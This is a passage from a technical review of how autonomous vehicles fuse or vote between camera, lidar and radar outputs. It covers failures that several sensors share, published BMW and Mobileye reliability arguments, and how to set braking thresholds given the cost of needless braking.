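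HydraFusion chooses branches for a whole scene, but the best sensor can differ from object to object. A distant pedestrian may return few lidar points and still be recognisable in the image, while a nearby car is easier to locate with lidar. MoME, another network described in *Repair Before You Fuse*, therefore sends each candidate object to a camera branch, a lidar branch or a joint branch. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses the same three branches, and its gate uses both the camera and lidar features near the object and a summary of conditions across the scene, such as weather and time of day.

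The gate learns from examples in which one sensor's data is damaged or hidden and the undamaged sensor's branch is labeled as the right choice. When both sensors are intact, the right choice is the joint branch. In tests, the gate sent most objects to the camera branch when the lidar failed and most to the lidar branch when the cameras failed.

On undamaged nuScenes recordings, the full network scored 71.1 mAP, compared with 70.7 for a version with only the joint branch, so the gate adds little when both sensors work. The order of training mattered much more. Training everything at once gave 65.7, while training the branches first, then the scene summary and finally the gate gave 71.1. This fits the argument that joint training neglects sensors, but Zhao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the gate's output is unstable early in training, before the branches are reliable, and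 this disrupts what each branch learns.

Branches can also specialise by weather. *AW-MoE* (2026) found that training a single branch on all kinds of weather pulls its weights in conflicting directions and makes its accuracy unstable. Weather-specific branches avoid this, but each has fewer recordings to learn from.

### Weighting parts of the camera image

When snow covers half the lens, a gate that accepts or rejects the whole camera image cannot use only the clear half. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) estimates the camera's reliability separately for each small area of the image. It adds a camera branch to an already trained lidar and 4D radar network, whose weights stay fixed.

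The difficulty is that nobody has labelled which parts of an image are reliable. Park and colleagues therefore gave each image one of three simple labels: "clean" if nothing obscures it, "noisy" if rain, snow or fog obscures all of it, and "mixed" otherwise. The method then works as follows:

1. For each spot where the lidar and radar provide features, the program finds the matching spot in the image. Calibration errors can shift the match, so it searches a window of 5 by 5 positions and takes the most similar one.
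2. Training makes the two sets of features more similar in clean images and less similar in noisy ones. It leaves out mixed images at this stage.
3. The resulting similarity at each spot, including spots in mixed images, becomes the target for a small network that predicts reliability R, from 0 to 1, using the image alone.
4. On the road, the program multiplies the camera features by 0.2 + 0.8R before combining them with the others. An area with R = 0 keeps a fifth of its strength.

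Park and colleagues tested this on K-Radar, a set of real recordings that includes fog, rain, sleet and snow. The table gives the average precision for cars, measured in a top-down view. The starting point was L4DR, a lidar and radar network.

| Network | Clean images | Mixed | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar only | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 | 77.5 |
| Camera added, everything trained together | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 | 77.8 |
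| Camera added, lidar and radar part fixed | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 | 78.6 |
| RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 | 82.0 |

When the images were fully obscured, an ordinary camera branch reduced the score by 3.4 points, and RAF removed that loss. With 3D-LRF, a weaker starting network, joint training with noisy images reduced the score from 38.8 to 25.4, while RAF kept it at 38.4.

The paper's headline gain of 6.5 points comes from comparing RAF, which uses a camera, with 3D-LRF, which doesn't. A fairer baseline is the same network with an ordinary camera branch and fixed lidar and radar weights. Against that baseline, RAF gains 2.7 points for 3D-LRF and 3.4 for L4DR.

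Park and colleagues also trained the L4DR version to learn its reliability map from detection errors instead of the clean and noisy labels. It scored 76.4, below the 78.6 of the version with no map. In this test, the network did not learn from detection errors alone which parts of the image were unreliable, even though learning this would have improved its detections.

RAF rates only the camera, so it cannot recognise a faulty lidar or radar. In the tests, it covered 72 metres ahead, less than the 75 metres the car in the motorway example needs to stop. The L4DR version processed about four frames per second, and at 30 metres per second a car travels 7 metres between frames.

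### Switching methods when sensors disagree

Mohammed, Ibrahim and Omar, in *FDSNet*, a 2025 paper, use the disagreement itself as the signal. Their program puts the features of each sensor into the same bird's-eye-view grid and calculates a score for each cell:

D = (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> ‖f<sub>m</sub> − μ‖²

Here M is the number of sensors, f<sub>m</sub> is the list of features from sensor m, and μ is the average of those lists. The program then averages D over the whole grid. If the result is below 0.5, the program averages the features and detects objects from them. Otherwise, each sensor's network produces its own detections, and the program merges them with weights based on their confidence.

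On undamaged nuScenes recordings with camera, lidar and radar, the switching version scored 75.9 mAP, compared with 73.2 for always fusing features and 74.3 for always fusing detections. Mohammed and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 using the same validation recordings, and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 74.2 and 74.8, so part of the gain may come from that choice.

The paper also contains numerical errors. The ten class scores listed for the camera-radar version average 60.3, but the paper gives their mean as 47.9. The paper reports an NDS of 78.1 for the full version, but its formula and error values give 75.8.

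Averaging over the grid also makes the switch insensitive to a single object. The grid covers 100 by 100 metres, and a lorry 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills 0.3% of it. If complete disagreement about the lorry raises D by 10 in its cells, the average rises by only 0.03. Mohammed and colleagues count this smoothing as an advantage because it suppresses isolated noise, but it also means the program would rarely react to a disagreement like the one in the motorway example. They acknowledge, however, that a misaligned camera could raise the score everywhere.

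### Reliability maps outside the network

All these methods encode their estimates of each sensor's reliability in trained weights, where engineers cannot easily check them. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings and recorded which of them detected each of 187,544 real objects.

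| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |

Only the camera detected a sizeable share of the small objects. Its advantage was greatest at 10 to 30 metres, where lidar points on a small object are sparse but the image is sharp enough. A fixed rule that trusts lidar at short range would therefore miss some pedestrians and cones. Lidar's advantage over the camera was larger behind the car than in front, possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens.

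Cao and colleagues used such results to build a map that gives each grid cell a reliability for the camera, S<sub>C</sub>, and one for the lidar, S<sub>L</sub>. These values depend only on distance, direction and the local density of lidar points, so an engineer can look them up for any place. The fusion network multiplies each sensor's usual weight by that sensor's S raised to a learned power, λ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the usual weights are equal, S<sub>C</sub> is 0.3, S<sub>L</sub> is 0.6 and λ is 1, the camera gets a third of the weight.

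Adding the map raised mAP by 1.3 points for TransFusion and 1.1 for BEVFusion, but by only 0.1 for GAFusion, which already adapts its fusion to the data. In BEVFusion, extra training without the map accounted for 0.3 points of the gain, and a map of random values made the result worse. The remaining gain suggests that BEVFusion had not learned some useful information about reliability, even though its input contained all the data the map uses.

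The map records how often each sensor misses real objects but not how often it reports objects that aren't there, so a sensor that reported an object everywhere would look perfectly reliable. The map also leaves out weather and lighting, because those labels apply to whole scenes and cannot explain why a camera detected one pedestrian in the rain and missed another.

### Accuracy in simulated bad weather

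Zhao and colleagues compared their network with others on nuScenes-C, which adds simulated weather and other damage to nuScenes recordings. The table gives mAP for some of the networks.

| Network | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
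| TransFusion | Both | 66.4 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| CMT | Both | 70.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| SARFusion | Both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

In fog, BEVFusion lost 14.4 points, almost as many as the lidar-only network, while the camera-only network lost only 6.8. This is consistent with BEVFusion depending mostly on lidar. In snow, the camera-only network failed almost completely, the lidar-only network lost 3.4 points, and BEVFusion lost 5.7, so the damaged images may have made BEVFusion's result worse.

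CMT hides whole sensors during training. It lost 8.9 points in fog, less than BEVFusion, but it lost 7.7 points in rain, compared with BEVFusion's 2.4. Training with missing sensors apparently does not prepare a network for every kind of damaged data.

SARFusion lost only 1.9 points in fog. The gate is probably not the only reason, because SARFusion was also trained on deliberately degraded sensor data. The tests of its separate parts used undamaged recordings, so they do not measure how much the gate contributed in fog. A comparison with the single joint branch, trained on the same degraded data and tested in the same fog, would separate the effect of the gate from that of the training data.

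Zhao and colleagues say that sunlight mainly affects images, but under simulated sunlight the camera-only network lost nothing and the lidar-only network lost 5.1 points. The simulation must therefore disturb the lidar data as well.

Other benchmarks damage the sensor data in different ways. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module for missing or corrupted data to BEVFusion and reports large gains on MultiCorrupt, which has ten kinds of degradation. *Repair Before You Fuse* warns against comparing such results across papers, because the type and severity of damage, the trained versions of the networks and the scoring software all differ. BEVFusion has a separate weakness to misalignment, which lowered its score by 7.7 points in the tests by Song and colleagues.

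### Confident errors and real weather

Most of these methods reduce a sensor's weight when its data look damaged or its detections have low confidence. A sensor that is confidently wrong shows neither sign. Malawade and colleagues give the example of a camera with raindrops on the lens, whose software may understate its uncertainty.

In the motorway example, a confidence-weighted merge like FDSNet's can miss the object if the camera network is overconfident. Suppose the radar network gives the object at 120 metres a score of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.6, while the camera network gives it a score of 0.02 with a confidence of 0.95. The merged score is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) / 1.55 = 0.36, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 reports an empty lane. If the camera software detected the glare and lowered its confidence to 0.3, the merged score would be 0.61 and the program would report the object.

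An overturned trailer in good light is a harder case. The image is sharp, so a method such as RAF would probably rate it as reliable even if the camera network did not recognise the trailer. Training with artificially fogged or missing images provides no examples of this failure. Recordings of unusual objects would help more, but they are scarce by definition.

Simulated damage may also differ from real damage. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones, because the objects, backgrounds and sensor characteristics differ. A network could learn to recognise the texture of simulated snow and still rely on the camera in real snow.

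*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trained networks on synthetic weather and tested them on real weather from K-Radar. Its method beat L4DR by 2.7 and 3.6 points in two versions of the test, averaged over six conditions such as fog and heavy snow. An advantage learned from simulated weather can carry over to real roads, but these margins do not measure how much accuracy each method lost in the move from synthetic to real weather.

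Real recordings have a different problem because the traffic changes along with the weather. In Park and colleagues' tests on K-Radar, L4DR scored 89.7 in fog and 76.8 in normal weather. Fog is unlikely to make cars easier to detect, so the foggy drives probably contained simpler scenes. Simulation can isolate the effect of the weather by showing the same street with and without fog, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation of that effect.

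## Voting between independent sensor channels

A wrong sensor reading with high confidence can mislead a fusion network, and nobody can calculate from the network's weights how often that will happen. Voting limits each sensor's influence to one vote. Each sensor feeds its own software, which decides without the other sensors whether the car must brake. Engineers call each pairing of sensor and software a channel, and a small program counts the channels' votes.

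Because the channels vote on whether to brake, the program doesn't have to work out which detections belong to the same object. That keeps it simple enough to test thoroughly, but it also lets channels agree by accident. If the radar falsely detects an object 60 metres ahead and the lidar falsely detects a different one at 30 metres, the program counts two votes for braking.

Voting discards weak evidence, just as object lists do, so three channels can each have some evidence of an obstacle and still all vote that the road is empty.

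### Three voting rules

Suppose each of three channels misses a real obstacle with probability ε and reports a nonexistent one on a clear road with the same probability. Assume for now that the errors are independent. The car can brake when any channel reports an obstacle, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

If each of the three channels independently misses a real obstacle with probability ε and reports a nonexistent one with the same probability, the voting rule determines how often the car makes each error. When one report is enough to make the car brake, it misses an obstacle only if all three channels miss it, which has probability ε³. It brakes for a nonexistent obstacle if at least one channel reports one, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)³, or nearly 3ε when ε is small. Requiring all three channels to report an obstacle swaps these two probabilities.

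If the car needs two reports, the vote is wrong when two or three channels are wrong. There are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, each with a probability of ε²(1 − ε), so the total is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

for misses and ghosts alike. With ε = 0.001, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule for braking | Misses per million obstacles | Ghosts per million checks of a clear road |
|---|---|---|
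| Single channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Any one of three | 0.001 | 2,997 |
| Two of three | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| All three | 2,997 | 0.001 |

Only the two-out-of-three vote does better than a single channel on both missed obstacles and false alarms. Its rates for the two errors are equal, but it would produce more false alarms on the road because a car checks a clear road far more often than it meets an obstacle. At ten checks per second, a car makes 36,000 checks an hour. If errors were independent from one check to the next, the two-out-of-three vote would cause false braking about once every nine hours, and the any-one rule would cause it 108 times an hour. Real errors last for several checks, so there would be fewer separate incidents, but the any-one rule would still be unusable without heavy filtering in each channel.

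Two sensors cannot form a majority when they disagree. Tesla's 2016 system required the camera and the radar to agree. If each sensor independently has a 0.001 chance of detecting an object that isn't there and the same chance of missing a real one, requiring agreement cuts false detections from 1,000 per million to 1, but raises misses from 1,000 per million to 1,999.

In the motorway example, where the radar reports an object and the camera reports an empty lane, a lidar would cast the deciding vote. If low sun has blinded the camera and the program still counts its output as a vote for an empty road, the radar and lidar must both detect the lorry, so misses rise from 3 per million to 1,999. If the program instead ignores the camera and brakes when either remaining channel reports an obstacle, there is 1 miss per million but 1,999 ghosts. A channel therefore needs a way to report that its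 reading is unusable.

### A worked example from BMW

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-out-of-three rule to channels with different error rates, using simplified numbers in its examples. BMW used the framework to develop and release its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road.

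In one example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians. One sensor detects every pedestrian in time for the car to stop, another misses one, and the third misses two. Dividing misses by encounters would give the best sensor a failure probability of zero, which 1,000 encounters cannot establish. Werling and colleagues instead use

p = (f + 1) / (n + 2)

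where f is the number of misses and n the number of encounters. This is the average estimate if every failure probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible before the test. It gives the sensors failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.

For unequal channels, the probability that the vote fails is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The three products are about 2, 3 and 6 in a million, and the last term is negligible. The vote therefore fails in about 11 in a million encounters, or 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system as a unit would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

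That saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and 1,000 encounters are too few to confirm this. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in those encounters, the formula would give a joint-miss probability of 1/1002, about 90 times the calculated figure. The rest of the improvement comes from assuming that sensors based on different physics fail for unrelated reasons.

### What happens when channels fail together

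Werling and colleagues give a counterexample that applies to the motorway case. Radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object.

Suppose 10% of obstacles are stationary, and each of these two channels misses 1% of those and none of the moving ones. Each channel then misses 0.1% of all obstacles. If the misses were unrelated, both channels would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But even though the channels err independently on any given stationary obstacle, both miss 1% × 1% of those, which is 10 in a million of all obstacles, or ten times as many.

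For this reason, Werling and colleagues estimate each channel's performance separately for each scenario, such as a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane. They also include causes outside the sensors, such as rain. Rain shortens the sensors' detection range and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together.

A simpler method, the beta-factor model, treats a fixed share of each channel's failures as common to all the channels. Suppose each channel misses 1,000 obstacles in a million and 1% of those misses are shared. The shared misses make the vote fail 10 times in a million. Each channel also has a 0.00099 probability of missing an obstacle independently, which adds 3 × 0.00099², or 2.9 failures in a million. The total is 12.9 failures in a million, compared with 3.0 if all the misses were independent.

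| Share of failures in common | Failed votes from shared causes, per million | Failed votes from coincidence, per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 10% | 100.0 | 2.4 | 102.4 |

Shared failures also remove most of the advantage of braking whenever any one channel reports an obstacle. If 1% of failures are shared, a car using that rule misses 10 obstacles in a million instead of 0.001, which is hardly better than with the two-out-of-three vote.

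Shared failures also reduce the benefit of better sensors. Halving each channel's failure probability cuts coincidental failures to a quarter but shared failures only to a half, so the total falls from 12.9 to 5.7. Removing the common causes would cut the total from 12.9 to about 3, even if the sensors' overall miss rates stayed the same.

Werling and colleagues warn that the percentage of failures that the channels share is hard to estimate because failures are rare. When a common cause is known, they recommend splitting the data by that cause and calculating the failure probabilities separately.

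### Voting in BMW's Level 3 system

In the framework's main example, the vehicle in front of the BMW steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the BMW's lane. The example assumes that this happens once in 50 hours of driving and that one collision in ten causes a severe injury. To keep such injuries to at most one in a billion hours, the BMW can fail to react in at most 1 of 2 million encounters.

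Nobody could stage enough tests to demonstrate that directly, so the example uses separate radar, camera and lidar channels. Each channel tracks objects, works out whether one is in the lane, and requests emergency braking if that object is closer than a safe distance, which depends on speed. The car brakes if at least two channels request it.

Three equally reliable, independent channels would meet the limit if each failed in about 1 of 2,450 encounters. If 1% of their failures were shared, each channel would have to be about eight times as reliable, failing in 1 of 20,000 encounters.

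The production system uses the votes as a check on sensor fusion. A "Comfort Channel", which combines all the sensors, normally plans the driving. Each sensor channel calculates its own safety limits, and if the car violates the limits of at least two channels, the system switches to a safe fallback path. This lets the car use weak evidence that voting would discard, without relying on the fused result alone for safety.

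A channel can also detect an obstacle too late. The two-out-of-three rule starts the response when the second channel detects the obstacle, so the middle of the three detection distances determines whether the car can stop in time. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h, with a reaction delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, needs 28 metres to stop. If its channels detect the obstacle at 60, 25 and 15 metres, the response starts at 25 metres and the car hits the obstacle at 24 km/h. Responding to the first report would have avoided the collision, while waiting for all three would have led to an impact at 49 km/h.

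Werling and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated encounters with the stopped car. In the example, the estimated rate of injuries at or above the second of three severity levels was 1.1 per million hours, about ten times the total allowed for all scenarios. High speed was the main cause because it shortened the detection distance in all three channels. Each channel waits for consistent readings before it reports an object, and a faster car covers more ground during that delay and needs more room to brake.

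Shortening the delay would have caused more false braking, and lowering the system's general speed limit would have made it available less often. Fleet data showed that vehicles usually stopped between lanes because the next lane was congested, so the designers instead limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic beside it. This reduced a risk common to all three channels. Adding another sensor with the same delay would have done little to reduce that risk.

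The example still leaves out some common causes. It assumes that the lane estimate, which comes from the camera, a map and satellite positioning, has no errors, yet all three channels appear to use it. If the estimate wrongly places the stopped car outside the lane, none of them requests braking.

BMW can't use voting to justify developing each channel to a lower safety level. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, allows this only if each channel meets the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues consider that impossible because every channel sometimes fails to detect objects.

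### Decisions that have no majority

Voting works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but not for the position of a lane, because three channels will almost never give exactly the same position. Allowing a tolerance only partly helps. If the tolerance is 30 centimetres and the channels place the centre of the lane at 0, 25 and 50 centimetres, the middle position is within tolerance of both the others, but those two are too far apart to match.

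Where a lane divides, averaging can be dangerous: if one channel follows the left branch and another follows the right, the average may lead into the barrier between the branches. Taking the middle value works for a single number, such as BMW's triggering distance, but a lane is a curve, and taking the middle value at each point can produce a path that switches from one channel's lane to another's partway along.

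Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz therefore propose Primary-Guardian-Fallback, which gives its three systems different jobs. The Primary predicts the lane, and the Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If the prediction passes, the car uses it; otherwise, it uses a separate prediction from the Fallback.

Suppose each system is wrong with probability ε and the errors are independent. For the Guardian, an error means accepting a bad prediction or rejecting a good one. The car then uses a wrong lane in three cases:

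| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong, accepts it | Right or wrong | ε² |
| Wrong | Right, rejects it | Wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |
| Right | Wrong, rejects it | Wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |

The total probability that the car uses a wrong lane is ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³, where ε is the probability that any one system fails. This is the same as for a two-out-of-three vote, because in both cases at least two systems have to fail. With ε = 0.001, the car uses a wrong lane about 3 times in a million.

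For yes-or-no decisions, majority voting and the Primary-Guardian-Fallback method always give the same answer. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree about whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them and so forms a majority.

Primary-Guardian-Fallback is just as vulnerable to shared errors. If old lane markings at roadworks mislead both the Primary and the Guardian, the car follows those markings and never uses the Fallback. The scheme also needs a Guardian that can judge a lane without relying on the information that misled the Primary.

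Werling and colleagues note that BMW's production system closely resembles this arrangement. Its Comfort Channel acts as the Primary, the separate sensor checks act as the Guardian, and the safe path is the Fallback.

### Mobileye's separately tested subsystems

Mobileye divides its sensors into a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem, each of which builds a complete model of the surroundings. The company's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared combining the subsystems to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that the company's planned robotaxis also run independent sensing systems in parallel.

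The separation greatly reduces the testing needed if the subsystems really are independent. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, sets a goal of 10 million hours between sensing failures that could cause a crash. Weast, who was responsible for automated vehicle standards at Mobileye, argues that a fleet of 100 cars could show within a few months that one subsystem averages 10,000 hours between failures. Multiplying the figures for two such subsystems gives 100 million hours, ten times the goal.

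Developers would have to demonstrate a fused system's full reliability directly, and do so again after every software update. Weast says that 10 million hours of testing at 30 miles per hour would require 30 billion miles and is clearly infeasible, but the correct distance is 300 million miles. Waymo reported in 2026 that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, so a large fleet could run such a test, though not for every update.

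Multiplying two average times between failures is also unsound, because the result depends on the unit. Each subsystem's 10,000 hours is 600,000 minutes, and multiplying the minutes gives 360 billion minutes, or 6 billion hours, instead of 100 million hours. The calculation in hours effectively treats any two failures within the same hour as simultaneous. If failures last only seconds, this is too pessimistic, and truly independent subsystems would fail together much less often than Weast calculated.

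Shared failures are a more serious problem for the argument. If 1% of each subsystem's failures affect both, they cause a joint failure about once in a million hours, ten times as often as Weast's goal allows. Meeting the goal would require reducing the shared portion to about 0.1%.

Weast says human drivers cause one injury crash every 50,000 hours, so a million hours would still be 20 times as long. But he notes that a million such cars driving at once would have about one accident an hour. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets a less demanding numerical minimum, a failure rate no worse than that of human drivers, and separately requires that unreasonable risks be eliminated. Two subsystems with some shared failures could meet the numerical minimum even if their combined reliability fell far short of the product of their separate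 reliabilities.

### Approximate independence

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do not assume that sensors are completely independent. They call two errors "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(both errors) ≤ c × P(error 1) × P(error 2)

Joint errors are at most c times as common as they would be under independence. If three subsystems each miss a danger with probability at most p, any two of them both miss it with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so a majority vote misses the danger with probability at most 3cp². Adding the same limit for ghosts gives a total of at most 6cp².

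Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. If the subsystems' errors are independent, each subsystem can make each type of mistake as often as about once in 77,000 hours and still meet that target. They therefore estimate that tests need on the order of 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

The mathematics is correct, but c may grow as the sensors improve, because coincidental failures become rarer much faster than shared ones. If 1% of failures are shared, c is about 11 when each subsystem fails once in 1,000 hours, and about 1,000 when it fails once in 100,000 hours. At one failure in 100,000 hours, the shared failures alone would cause a mistake every 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate.

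Measuring c directly would also eliminate the reduction in data, because to confirm that c is at most 10 for such subsystems, engineers would have to show that a pair fails together no more than once in a billion hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead argue that the sensors' errors are approximately independent because the sensors fail in different ways. Cameras and radar have different weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argue that cameras tend to miss objects in fog while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, so the two would rarely make the same type of mistake at the same time.

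Fog also makes lidar miss real objects. In the thickest artificial fog that Ikeda and colleagues tested, a typical lidar would have lost most of the points from real objects, and a camera might miss the same objects.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a lidar in heavy fog would flag high speed as dangerous, so the car would already be driving slowly. This protection works if the lidar software detects that its data no longer show whether the road ahead is clear. If the software filters out the fog points and treats the remaining gap as free space, the lidar will not trigger a slowdown.

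### Shared data, maps and computers

Different sensors can also fail together because their software was trained on the same data. BMW trained its example channels on separate datasets and checked the training tools for errors that could affect every channel. Datasets recorded separately on similar roads may still lack the same rare objects, such as an overturned trailer.

Mobileye's slides describe automatic labelling that can use a powerful lidar to find objects in recordings. If a black car reflects too little laser light to be labelled, a camera network trained on those labels may learn to ignore similar cars. The camera and lidar could then both miss a car that is clearly visible in the image. The slides also describe one large "teacher" network that trains smaller networks for different products, and errors could spread that way too. The slides do not show that both of Mobileye's safety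 subsystems learn from the same labels or teacher.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes greater separation. It places a voter within a perception path based on trained networks and adds a fallback path that uses no AI, so an error shared by the networks need not affect the fallback. Weather or power problems could still affect both paths.

A shared map can also link channels. In Mobileye's 2017 design, the map supplies the shape of the lanes and helps convert camera detections into positions on the road. The car can use its cameras to find its position on the map. If the radar-lidar subsystem also relied on that position, a camera error could affect both subsystems. An outdated map could also make both place an obstacle in the wrong lane. Mobileye lists maps among its safety measures but does not explain how much each subsystem depends on them.

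*Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) concludes that several separate control units withstand hardware faults with a shared cause better than one unit containing several processors. If faults are independent, the single unit is more reliable. Systems that need only one working component were the most reliable, but they could not check their own results by majority vote.

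Their calculations also show that voting can make a system less reliable when faults are permanent. If each computer has a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours and is never repaired, it has a 50% chance of having failed by about 6,900 hours. After that, a group of three that needs two working computers is less likely to be working than a single computer.

### More false braking with two subsystems

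Mobileye calculates the chance of missing an object by multiplying the chances that each subsystem misses it. This works for braking only if a report from either subsystem is enough to stop the car.

Letting either subsystem brake nearly doubles the number of false alarms. If each falsely triggers emergency braking once in 10,000 hours, the car will brake unnecessarily about once in 5,000 hours. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, this would happen about 20 times a day.

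Mobileye's researchers have described the danger of false detections differently. Weast treats them mainly as a source of discomfort and says that braking for one will not cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a false detection can be dangerous at high speed when another car is close behind. The 2017 design reduces this risk by requiring two of three subsystems to report a danger. Two subsystems cannot provide this protection if either can trigger braking alone.

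## Deciding whether to brake while the sensors still disagree

Fusion and voting can leave a car with an uncertain answer, such as a 23% chance that there is a lorry in its lane. The car still has to choose what to do, even if it chooses to carry on at the same speed. The best choice depends on how likely the obstacle is and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The braking threshold

Let p be the probability of an obstacle, F the cost of braking needlessly and M the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not braking has an expected cost of pM. Braking is therefore the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

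p > F / (F + M)

If missing an obstacle is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the braking threshold is a probability of 0.01. The car should then brake for a 2% chance of an obstacle, even though 98 of every 100 such stops would be unnecessary. A threshold of 0.5, which many detectors use for reporting an object, would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

With a threshold of 0.01, whether the car should brake in the motorway example depends on how common obstacles are. The earlier calculations started from prior odds of 1 to 20, which is far too high for an ordinary stretch of motorway, and gave the object at 120 metres a probability of 0.23 even when the camera had a clear view of bare road. If one place in 1,000 contains an obstacle, a radar report with a likelihood ratio of 60 raises the probability to 0.057, and the car should brake. If only one in 100,000 does, the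 same report raises it to just 0.0006, which is too low to justify braking.

A low threshold also requires the software to estimate small probabilities accurately enough to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. Detector scores are often poor estimates of probability even in the middle of the range.

### What needless braking costs

If F were zero, the threshold would be zero too, and the car would brake even for a drink can. But when a car brakes suddenly, the driver behind may not stop in time, and passengers can be injured. False alarms may also make drivers distrust the system and switch it off, which removes its protection against real obstacles. Uber delayed emergency braking by one second to limit false alarms.

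NHTSA has investigated needless braking in several kinds of vehicle:

| Vehicles | Reports | Involving a crash | Involving an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | At least 1,294 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 3 |
| Freightliner and Western Star lorries | 347 | 24 | 13 |
| Zoox self-driving cars | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Most of these are allegations by drivers. The investigation summaries show the harm needless braking can do, but they don't include the sensor readings, so they don't show how often sensor disagreement causes such braking.

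The Tesla reports concern cruise control and other driver assistance, not emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Some of the data matched the timing of Tesla's mid-2021 switch from camera-radar fusion to cameras alone. Reports had fallen to 19 in 2025, after software updates in 2022. NHTSA closed the case because the hazard was low, but it did not rule out a defect.

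The lorries have a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports, including one of a death. The manufacturer, Daimler, said the vast majority of activations were very brief and cut speed by only 5 mph. About 7% of the reports involve a crash, but people are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt, so the true share is probably lower.

In the CR-V and Accord investigation, NHTSA counted more injury incidents than crashes, so some people must have reported injuries without a collision. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. NHTSA's file on the Insight and Passport lists eight injured people in three incidents.

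Zoox had only 258 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that their hard braking contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gives the example of a car braking unexpectedly when a motorcyclist approaches quickly from behind. Zoox fixed the problem with a software update.

F therefore depends on how hard the vehicle brakes, what is behind it and whether a driver can override the braking. If a motorcycle close behind makes needless braking ten times as harmful, the threshold in the example rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. A car with rear sensors could adjust its threshold to the traffic behind it.

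### The cost of waiting

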